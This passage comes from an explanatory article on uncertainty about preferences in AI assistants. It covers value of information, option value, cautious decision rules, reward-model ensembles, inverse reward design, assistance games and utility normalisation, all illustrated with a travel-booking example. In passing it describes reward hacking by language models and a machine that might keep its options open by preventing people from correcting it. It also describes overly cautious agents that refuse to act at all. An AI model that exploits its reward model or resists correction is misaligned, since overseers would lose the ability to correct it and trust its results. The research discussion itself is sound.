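|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0 |

At 80 per cent, the answer is not useful enough to justify interrupting Ada, so the assistant books the coach without asking. At 60 per cent, her answer would move the probability of "speed" to 0.79 or 0.63. The coach is the best option in both cases, so her answer would not change the booking, and a system has a reason to learn about preferences only when it might act differently as a result.

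One participant in the discussion of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* asked whether an agent would need a deeper goal of discovering its utility function before it behaved this way. The reply was that it wouldn't, because the agent can imagine that someone has drawn a utility function at random from its prior and will score it on that function. The agent then has a reason to learn which function was drawn, purely as a means to a higher score.

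Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in reply to michaelcohen that a distribution makes a difference only while there is still something to learn. He uses the term "utility uncertainty" because it describes the change to the code, which replaces a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions. They disagreed about how long the effect lasts. michaelcohen wrote that the expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast" as the agent acts, and Shah pointed out that the theorem michaelcohen cited covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. michaelcohen answered that he believed the total gain over all time is finite, which would make the gain at time t shrink faster than 1/t. A finite total doesn't guarantee this, because occasional large gains could come at longer and longer intervals, but it does mean the system can't keep learning at a steady rate.

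If the system stops learning, its beliefs at that point matter a great deal. michaelcohen thought it would need a good grasp of the true utility function, perhaps enough to identify the best policy. Shah considered that too strict, since a household robot can clean regularly without ever finding the ideal schedule. Shah's own doubts about the approach were that it is hard to build a distribution guaranteed to include the true utility function, and hard to interpret behaviour correctly as evidence about that function.

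*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example of the first of these difficulties. An assistant can book Alice a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Alice says she wants the shortest, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. If the assistant considers only the possibilities that she cares solely about time or solely about price, it will conclude that the best flight must be the $9 one or the $1 one. Yet someone who would pay $2 to save an hour should take the $6 flight. The assistant would assign no value to asking about a compromise that its distribution leaves out, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the distribution to cover the trade-offs in between.

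### Keeping options open

Asking Ada is useful only if the assistant can still act on her answer. If it has already bought a non-refundable coach ticket, it will learn too late that she wanted the flight. A system that expects to learn therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. Economists call the value of keeping choices open "option value".

Suppose the assistant can't reach Ada now, but might before the booking deadline. It can buy the coach ticket at once, or pay 1 to hold a seat on each of the three services. If the chance of reaching her in time is p, holding the seats is worth 10p + 8(1 − p) − 1, or 7 + 2p. Buying the coach ticket is worth 8, so the assistant should hold the seats if p is above one half. The assistant is equally unsure of Ada's tastes whatever the value of p, which affects only its chance of resolving that doubt.

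Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version. In their model, a person knows the true reward function R and the machine doesn't. At each step there is a probability p that the person reveals it completely, and the machine can neither bring this about nor learn anything beforehand. Until then, the machine should act as if its reward in state s were

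(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V*(s)],

where R̄ is the mean reward and V*(s) is the total reward that an agent who knew R could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted more heavily than before. The first part rewards doing well on average now, and the second rewards being in a position to do well once the answer arrives. They compare this to a driver without a passenger, who waits where she can quickly reach many likely customers. As the expected wait for the answer grows without limit, the second part drops out and the machine can't do better than maximise the mean reward. The theorem is reassuring only under its assumption about the person's message, since a real machine might also protect its options by preventing people from correcting it.

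Planning for all of this at once is expensive, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues add a penalty for destroying options. The impact of an action is

Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q(s, do nothing) − Q(s, a), 0)],

where Q is the total reward available after the action under a given reward function, and the average runs over the distribution. If the assistant can wait for free, buying the coach ticket has an impact of 2, the flight 2.8 and the train 5.76. The agent subtracts a multiple of the impact from the value of each action and takes the action with the highest result. Earlier methods penalised any plan with a large impact. This one lets the agent start such a plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option, so that it can ask first.

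They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where no step can be undone. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. If one source of evidence favours cake and another favours toast, the agent should make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop.

Given the same evidence, how much the agent should hold back depends on how its sources might be wrong. In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both gave a small reward for pasta. If each source may be wrong about its favourite, pasta could be the best dish, and the agent should leave the flour alone. If the right behaviour must lie somewhere between what the two sources recommend, pasta is ruled out and the agent should make dough. A broader distribution protects against more mistakes in the evidence but leaves the agent with less that it can safely do. Even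 the two methods that balanced cake and toast best sometimes did nothing when they should have made dough.

### Rules that respond to spread

Everything so far follows from maximising expected utility, which gives a system no reason for caution once it has stopped learning. Some designers want caution even then, and use rules that depend on how much an option's utility varies across the distribution. The mean utility function doesn't contain this information, so these rules need the full distribution even when the system will learn nothing more.

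Suppose Ada has chosen the flight over the train twice, which raises the probability of "speed" to 0.87, and the assistant has to book now. The worst-case rule ranks options by their lowest utility under any hypothesis. Conditional value at risk, a milder rule, averages utility over only the worst cases, here the worst fifth of the probability. A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, here a tenth, from the mean utility.

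| | Expected utility | Worst case | Average of the worst fifth | Mean minus a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 8.7 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Coach | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Train | 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |

Expected utility selects the flight, and all three cautious rules select the coach. The cautious ranking in distributional preference learning is the same kind of rule, since it orders answers by a value near the bottom of each answer's range.

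Variance is harder to calculate when a system acts over many steps. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a recursive equation for the variance of a policy's total reward when the reward function is unknown. It assumes that the rewards in different states are independent, which is often untrue of preferences. If Ada cares about speed on one leg of a journey, she presumably cares about it on the next. For two identical flights, the variance would be 23 if her tastes on each were independent and 45 if they were the same, so assuming independence can make a plan look much safer than it is.

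The main objection to these rules is that they depart from expected utility in ways that can be hard to defend. Suppose the coach company adds a voucher worth another 20 to Ada if she cares about cost, and nothing if she cares about speed. The voucher can't make her worse off, but it raises the mean by 2.6 and the variance by 45. The coach's score under the variance penalty therefore falls from 8 to 6.1, and the assistant would choose the coach without the voucher over the coach with it.

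The worst-case rule goes wrong in a different way, by ignoring probabilities. Under the noisy-choice formula, no choice Ada makes can rule a hypothesis out, so the assistant would still book the coach after she had taken the flight a thousand times. It would also pay nothing for an answer that was 99 per cent reliable.

A worst-case rule can also make a system too cautious to act at all. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that Ada no longer wants to travel, in which case any booking is worth −5 to her. Otherwise, she values the coach at 8. Booking nothing is worth 0 under every hypothesis. Booking the coach has an expected utility of 7.87, but a system following the worst-case rule books nothing. With a wide enough set of hypotheses, the rule gives hardly any guidance. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies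 an earlier result to a machine that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which that policy is half as bad as the worst one it could have followed. A designer who wants useful behaviour from a worst-case rule therefore has to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and much of the system's behaviour then depends on that decision instead of on probabilities.

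The better argument for caution is that the probabilities may be wrong. If Ada chooses more carelessly than the assistant assumes, with a β of 0.05 instead of 0.1, her same two choices support a probability of only 0.72 for "speed". The coach then has the higher expected utility, and an assistant following the cautious rules would have booked it even with the wrong posterior.

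## What experiments show about keeping the distribution

After Ada has chosen the flight over the train twice, an assistant that maximises expected utility books the flight, and one that follows a cautious rule books the coach. If the assistant can reach her for a penalty of 1, asking her is better still. Experiments that compare a system that keeps a distribution with one that doesn't often change several things at once. The new system averages several models, avoids options of uncertain value and perhaps also collects better evidence. The most useful comparisons change one thing at a time, so that readers can tell which change produced an improvement.

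### Averaging and caution in ensembles

RLHF often leads to over-optimisation. As training raises the reward model's score for an answer, people's actual opinion of the answers improves for a while and then tends to fall, because the language model has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ensemble prevents this. Human judges are expensive, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of answers instead. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, on answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then optimised a language model against the small models and used the large one to measure the result.

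One experiment compared a single small model with three ways of combining five scores. The first way takes the average. The other two are cautious and use either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

The first optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With clean labels, all three combinations improved the final result by up to about 30 per cent over a typical single model, and none over-optimised, so averaging was enough. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75 per cent, but the plain average eventually over-optimised, while the two cautious rules did not. One bad model can distort an average. If four models score an answer at 2 and the fifth scores it at 12, the average is 4, which beats an answer that all five score at 3. If the lowest score is used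 instead, the first answer gets 2 and loses to the second.

In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. With a cautious ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and performance was much worse. A developer can therefore prevent over-optimisation without any distribution, but performance suffers more because the KL penalty discourages every change, while a variance penalty discourages only those on which the reward models disagree.

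The large reward model was a single fixed function, and the flipped labels were random. Coste and colleagues therefore measured protection against uncertainty about a single fixed preference. Their experiment did not include people who want different things.

### Errors that the members share

The five models in each of these ensembles began as copies of the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles like these with ensembles whose members also came from separate pretraining runs. The ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better, and both kinds did better than individual reward models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting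 faults in the reward model. In several cases, every member of the ensemble made a similar mistake.

Suppose five reward models are trained on Ada's past bookings, and the booking site always listed the fastest service first. If Ada usually clicks the first option, all five may score services as if she cares about speed. Both the average score and the lowest score are then wrong. The variance is close to zero, so an assistant that asks only when its models' scores differ will not ask her.

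If each model's error has a variance of 10, with 6 from a component that all the models share and 4 from a component that is independent in each, then the average of five models has an error variance of 6 + 4/5 = 6.8. The average of a hundred has 6.04, so adding models soon stops helping. Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent component, so a variance penalty captures less than half of the real uncertainty.

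Making ensemble members more independent also takes more computation. Coste and colleagues recommend ensembles partly because fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes much less computation than pretraining a larger one, but the better ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* need several pretraining runs. Even fine-tuned ensembles take extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate uncertainty from one trained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several ensemble designs that need less memory and computation. These include a shared network with several heads and a shared network to which each member adds its own small set of weights, a technique called LoRA. An earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. The members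 of such ensembles share most of their weights, so they probably share more of their errors too.

A third design averages the weights of several reward models into one, which improves reliability on unfamiliar inputs. The merged model gives each answer a single score, without the spread between the original models' scores, so this benefit of an ensemble doesn't require keeping a distribution.

### Caution where evidence is thin

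Caution has a clearer role when a system meets something its evidence never covered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep to dirt paths instead of grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive straight through lava.

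Their method treats the written function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose the function with a particular training environment in mind, and that she was more likely to choose one that works well there:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the written function produces in training).

This method uses the noisy-choice formula again, with reward functions as the options. If the training environment has no lava, a true reward function that penalises lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that rewards it. The posterior is therefore narrow for the value of grass and wide for the value of lava, so a robot that avoids places of uncertain value goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that in simulated grid worlds this approach substantially outperformed taking the reward literally.

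Keeping the distribution would have helped little here without the caution. If the prior makes lava as likely to be good as bad, the mean value of lava is zero, and a robot that maximises the mean will cross it as readily as the literal robot does.

How the cautious rule is defined also matters. According to *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a planner can maximise the worst-case reward in each state or over a whole route, or it can compare each state with a reference point. The state-by-state version is the most pessimistic because it can assume a different hypothesis at every step. A reference point is useful because adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged but can change which hypothesis is the worst case. If we add 100 to every number in Ada's "cost" column, the lowest values for the flight, coach and train become 10, 8 and 2, and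 the worst-case rule selects the flight instead of the coach.

### Separating caution from the distribution

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) separately tested the effects of caution and of keeping the distribution. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of comparisons between recorded paths and takes into account how often each path appears in them. In its simplest form, it uses a path's wins and losses to build a distribution over the path's chance of beating an average one. A path that won three of four comparisons has the same success rate as one that won 300 of 400, but with a uniform prior, the first path's distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.18 and the second's about 0.02. The method then looks for the policy with the best average result in the worst tenth of cases.

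In the first experiments, a simulated ball had to cross a maze. A short route led through a region where random disturbances pushed the ball around, and a longer route avoided that region. The table shows the average number of steps the ball spent in the risky region.

| Method | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 273 | 121 | 71 |
| Five models, averaged | 266 | 126 | 107 |
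| Five models, with caution | 172 | 98 | 54 |
| UA-PbRL | 86 | 5 | 28 |

Averaging five models did not consistently keep the ball out of the risky region. Adding caution helped, and it worked better with UA-PbRL's distribution than with an ensemble's. Caution lowered the mean reward only slightly in the second and third mazes, but in the first, adding it to the ensemble lowered the mean reward from 41 to 25. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers ran each method only four times and the runs varied a great deal. In the first maze, for example, UA-PbRL's 86 steps had a standard deviation of 86.

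Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test on a simulated four-legged robot. In one version they removed the caution from their method, and in another they kept the caution but replaced the learned prior with a flat one.

| Version | Mean reward | Average of the worst tenth | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Learned prior, no caution | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
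| Caution, flat prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| Learned prior and caution | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

Each part alone helped only modestly with the risky region, but together they more than halved the time the robot spent there. They also gave the robot a slightly lower mean reward than the ordinary model. With a simulated swimming robot, the full method had the lowest mean reward of the seven methods tested but the best results in the worst tenth of cases.

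More caution was not always safer. When the researchers made the four-legged robot plan for the worst twentieth of cases instead of the worst tenth, its steps in the risky region fell only from 22 to 19. Its mean reward fell from −1,896 to −2,084. Its average reward in the worst tenth of cases, which the extra caution was supposed to improve, also fell, from −2,215 to −2,420.

These experiments mix preference uncertainty with factual uncertainty. The disturbances were facts about the world, but they also made the risky paths more varied, so each path appeared in fewer comparisons. In the mazes, the simulated judge preferred risky paths 60 per cent of the time, yet the researchers counted every step in the risky region as a violation. To measure the value of caution about preferences alone, they would have needed a region with few comparisons and no disturbances. A cautious system might make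 a long detour around such a region for no benefit, just as a cautious assistant might never book Ada a sleeper train because it has no record of her taking one.

Caution can also raise the average reward when it avoids rare but large losses. Xu and colleagues ran four tests with comparisons from real people and random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. In one test, UA-PbRL earned a mean reward of 1,153, compared with 426 for a single reward model. In another, the two were nearly equal, at 551 and 553.

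Finally, they fine-tuned two small language models on data that prioritised safe answers. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 280 test prompts with those of the original models. The comparison included a cautious version of distributional preference learning (DPL).

| Training method | Wins with TinyLlama-1.1B | Wins with Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Cautious DPL | 60.7% | 62.9% |
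| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Both cautious methods beat ordinary RLHF. They differed from each other by the equivalent of about one prompt for the smaller model and eight for the larger, too few to establish which is better. The researchers had also selected training data in which safe answers outnumbered harmful ones, so a method that avoids rare answers would avoid harmful ones. If good answers to unusual questions had been rare instead, the same method might have suppressed them.

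UA-PbRL needs an extra model to estimate how reliable the comparisons are. For Llama-3-8B, training this model took about two hours on eight GPUs, the same as training the reward model. Each pass of policy training took about six hours.

### Choosing what to ask

A distribution can also guide which evidence to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They used an ensemble of three reward models. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions varied most.

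To test whether it helped to choose pairs by how much the reward models disagreed, Christiano and colleagues kept the ensemble but chose the pairs at random. A program that knew the true reward answered in place of people. On some tasks, random selection worked better. They called their rule a crude approximation and said that a system should ideally select questions by their value of information. Disagreement can differ from value of information because reward models may disagree sharply about something that would not change what the system does.

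The timing of the questions also affected the result. When the comparisons covered only clips from the beginning of training, the reward model didn't learn enough about the situations the agent reached later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. A system with a single reward model can do this too, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping a distribution.

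Better questions save money only if answers are expensive. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The saving could be much larger if each answer required an expert.

### Learning by watching

An assistant can also learn what a person wants while they work together. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. Earlier working examples had around ten possible reward functions or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the block-building game Minecraft to build one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The person sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to the building and lose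 1 for each incorrect one.

No program could list all those houses, so a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location from everything both players have done. The assistant searches ahead through possible moves, predicts how the person will respond, and scores each move by its average reward under the estimated probabilities. The assistant needs only that average to choose a move at any one moment, so the advantage of keeping the distribution has to come from updating it as the person acts.

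One test supports this. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25 per cent to about zero, even though the assistant could still see the current state of the building. The simulated person took 192 actions instead of 154, close to the 200 needed without an assistant in the main tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others. One, a "pretrained" assistant, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the person's next moves, much as autocomplete does. The other, an imitation assistant, received further training on recordings of a skilled human helper.

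| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human helper's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

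The AssistanceZero results are good evidence that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of possible goals, but weaker evidence for keeping the distribution. The imitation assistant had recordings of only nine games with the human helper, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million moves with a simulated person. The study did not test a version that updated its beliefs in the same way but acted on the most probable house. It also had no full RLHF baseline, because it is hard to judge one move out of context. The assistant could not ask questions.

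Uncertainty about the goal also made PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, too cautious. It built almost nothing in the same game, because most of its blocks were wrong early in training and it learned to stop placing them. Even after the researchers changed the training to encourage building, it completed only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero avoided this problem by learning to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. Most of the extra computation was in training, where the system simulated 100 lookaheads for each move. The trained network performed just as well without them.

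The assistant's success also depended on its model of the person. The researchers trained assistants with eight simulated people. The assistants that practised with nearly optimal builders, one of which approximated the noisy-choice formula, performed worst with the other simulated people. The best assistants practised with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players.

### What an assistant can guarantee

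Experiments in one game can't show how well an assistant could do in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove bounds for a simpler game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes an action. The assistant, which sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both receive the same reward.

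The benchmark is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, one for each player, chosen with full knowledge of all the preferences. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that approach about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the benchmark. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total shortfall from that level over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), or √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore reduces the bound on the shortfall per round by a factor of about 3 without the code and 10 with it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

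The assistant in these results can use any learning algorithm that adapts quickly enough when the best response to the person's actions changes, so it doesn't need a posterior over preferences. But the theorem relies on strong assumptions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, but one that books Ada's trips may never learn how much she valued them. The person must also follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes how she signals what she wants. Her preferences may change from round to round, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes in response to what the assistant does.

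## The problem of scale when averaging over preferences

Every average so far has counted a 10 in the speed column of Ada's table the same as a 10 in the cost column. Her preferences don't justify this, because 0, 80 and 100 describe a cost-minded Ada exactly as well as 0, 8 and 10 do.

After Ada chooses the flight over the train once, "speed" has a probability of 0.72. The table gives the averages for three ways of writing the same two sets of preferences.

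| | Flight | Coach | Train | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 7.2 | 8 | 4.24 | Coach |
| Cost column × 10 | 7.2 | 28.16 | 29.44 | Train |
| Speed column × 10 | 72 | 59.84 | 17.2 | Flight |

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the decision. If we add 100 to every number in the cost column, all three averages go up by 28 and the coach stays first. The problem comes only from the choice of unit. The average multiplies each utility function by its probability, so multiplying a function by ten affects the decision just as multiplying its odds by ten would. Multiplying the cost column by ten is equivalent to raising the probability of "cost" from 0.28 to 0.80.

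With the strike and the fog, this can't happen, because both columns come from one utility function and any rescaling applies to both.

The scale also affects whether the assistant asks Ada what she wants. With the original numbers, her answer is worth 2 and interrupting her has a disutility of 1, so it asks. If everything under "cost" is multiplied by 100, including the disutility of interrupting her, the expected disutility of interrupting her becomes 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 100 = 28.72, while her answer is worth 5.76. The assistant then books the train without asking.

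In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) studied decisions made by averaging expected utility over a distribution of utility functions. He pointed out that these decisions can change depending on how each function is represented, and used the axioms of decision theory to examine when they are sensible.

### Two elephants and one human

The problem resembles a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Someone picks an envelope and reasons that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. She concludes that it holds 1.25 times as much on average, so she should switch. But the same reasoning then supports switching back. Her mistake is to use "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, when that amount differs between the two cases. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, switching either gains £10 or loses £10.

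Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, uses an example with two elephants and a human to show that the puzzle has a solution for factual uncertainty but not for moral uncertainty. In the factual version, we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute, and we want to produce more happiness, measured by the firing of neurons in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have studied human brains in detail, so we know the human's happiness is 1. The two elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.

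If the human's value is the unit, the elephants are worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25. If the elephants' value is the unit, the human is worth either 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25. But the size of the second unit differs between the two cases. In the first unit, switching from the human to the elephants either loses 0.5 or gains 1, an expected gain of 0.25, and switching back has an expected loss of 0.25, so we should create the elephants.

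In the moral version, we know all the facts about both brains but not how much an elephant matters. One utility function makes two elephants worth half a human, and another makes them worth two humans. Each has a probability of 0.5. If we set the human's value at 1 in both functions, the average value is 1.25 for the two elephants and 1 for the human. If we then multiply the first function by 1,000, which changes none of the preferences it represents, the averages become 251 for the elephants and 500.5 for the human. There are no original units to go back to in this version. Tomasik concludes that any such average contains an arbitrary assumption about scale, and that this is the same problem as comparing the strength of two people's preferences.

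### A shared unit

The obvious remedy is to measure both utility functions in something that has value under both, such as money. Suppose the flight costs £100 more than the train and saves five hours. An hour is worth £40 to Ada if she cares about speed and £5 if she cares about cost.

| Advantage of the flight over the train | Ada cares about speed | Ada cares about cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
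| In pounds | 100 | −75 | 51 |
| In hours | 2.5 | −15 | −2.4 |

Given the same information about Ada, an assistant that counts in pounds books the flight, while one that counts in hours books the train. Counting in pounds assumes that a pound matters equally to her under either hypothesis, so the hypotheses differ only in how much she values time. Counting in hours assumes that an hour matters equally, so they differ only in how much she values money. "Ada cares about cost" could mean either that money matters more to her than it otherwise would or that time matters less, and the assistant can't tell which from her choices between speed and cost.

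Commenters on *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* had a similar disagreement. One supposed that a human life is either worth the same as a chicken's or worth a million times as much, with equal probability. Averaging makes a human about twice as valuable as a chicken if the human is the unit, but about 500,000 times as valuable if the chicken is. Another participant suggested asking how much money one would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. The reply was that this makes the dollar the unit, and that one could just as well ask how many chickens one would kill. The participant who had suggested money answered that his real unit was effort, and ultimately his own pleasure and pain, which he experiences directly, unlike the number of chickens in the world. This is a reason to prefer one unit to another, but it still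 assumes that the pain of an hour's work counts equally under both hypotheses.

Money may nevertheless be a good enough common scale in practice. In the discussion of Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one commenter proposed giving a dollar the same value under every utility function, because most decisions involve small changes and the dollar measures those well. For utility functions that place almost no value on dollars, he suggested using a small share of everything a person owns instead. He later found a fault in the proposal. Suppose each additional dollar spent on a goal does less good than the one before. If the agent spends less on that goal, the next dollar spent on it would do more good, so the rule scales the function down to keep the dollar's value constant. The agent then spends even less, and eventually nothing. The commenter still thought the approach sane for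 value learning, though not for moral uncertainty.

### Common best and worst outcomes

Another remedy fixes the utilities of two outcomes instead of fixing one unit. In the usual procedure, which Braziunas and Boutilier describe in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), the best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any other outcome has a utility of p if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

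The procedure can put different hypotheses on one scale if they agree about which outcome is best and which is worst. Ada's three options don't meet this condition, since the flight is the best under "speed" and the worst under "cost". But the assistant could add two outcomes that do. Suppose a free seat on the flight would be worth 12 to her under either hypothesis, and paying for the flight and missing it would be worth −8. On the new scale, the flight, coach and train are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 if she cares about speed, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 if she cares about cost. The averages are 0.76, 0.80 and 0.61. Multiplying the cost column by ten no longer changes these averages, because it also multiplies the 12 and the −8.

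The averages also mean that booking the coach is as good for Ada as an 80 per cent chance of the free flight and a 20 per cent chance of missing a flight she paid for. This holds only if the difference between those two outcomes matters equally to her under both hypotheses. That is the same kind of assumption as a constant value for the pound, applied to a pair of outcomes.

Tomasik reports an example by Alex Mennen in which the right choice depends on this assumption. Someone prefers C to B and B to A. The gap between A and C is either twice or ten times the gap between A and B, with equal probability. She can have B for certain, or a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A. If A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, then B is worth 0.5 or 0.1, so its expected value is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. But if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, then C is worth 2 or 10,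 so the gamble's expected value is 1.2, compared with 1 for B. C is the best outcome and A the worst under both hypotheses, yet which option is better still depends on which gap we hold constant.

### Normalising by range or variance

Some methods derive the scale from the utility functions themselves, so nobody has to find a unit that they share. Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, gives every function the same distance between its highest and lowest values. Variance normalisation makes the variance of each function's values the same. On Ada's three options, these are the averages:

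| | Flight | Coach | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.73 |

Both methods select the coach, whatever numbers the assistant starts from. But the result can depend on options that nobody will take. Adding a taxi for the whole journey, worth 9 to Ada if she cares about speed and −90 if she cares about cost, increases the range of the cost column from 10 to 100. Range normalisation then shrinks the differences in that column between the flight, the coach and the train to a tenth of their former size. The flight now scores 0.97 and the coach 0.81, and variance normalisation also selects the flight. Armstrong notes that every normalisation has this weakness unless it lets one utility function determine the result or allows outcomes that every function ranks below an available alternative.

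In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond to a related problem by normalising over all the decisions a person might face, not just the one at hand. If we normalise within each decision, range normalisation sets the gap between two options to 1 under every hypothesis, so each choice between two options becomes a vote. Three equally probable hypotheses that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB would then lead the system to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Normalising over all decisions prevents such cycles and allows a choice to matter a great deal under one hypothesis and hardly at all under another. However, it requires the assistant to have probabilities for every decision it might face on Ada's behalf.

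Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by a "principle of equal say", under which equally probable moral theories should have equal influence on a person's decisions. They reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two categories. Their example is Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion happy lives down to ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so it implies that she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001 per cent. Variance normalisation reduces this effect because it takes account of how values are spread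 between the extremes. They also derive variance normalisation from axioms under both of their precise definitions of "equal say", and tentatively prefer it.

Tomasik has a different objection to the zero-one rule. If someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals does, then under the rule she should probably act selfishly, because she can change her own welfare by a much larger fraction of its range than she can the welfare of all animals on Earth.

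Armstrong, who worked with the other three on the problem, was less satisfied with variance normalisation. Its results change if an option appears twice. For example, if the probability of "speed" is 0.75, variance normalisation selects the coach when the assistant's list contains the flight once, but selects the flight when two websites list it. The weights can also change when a system distinguishes situations by a detail irrelevant to every utility function, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Range normalisation avoids both faults, but a commenter pointed out that no one can list every possible policy in a realistic problem, and that variance is easier to estimate from a sample than the range. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can also recommend a series of choices that every theory under consideration rates as worse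 than the opposite choices.

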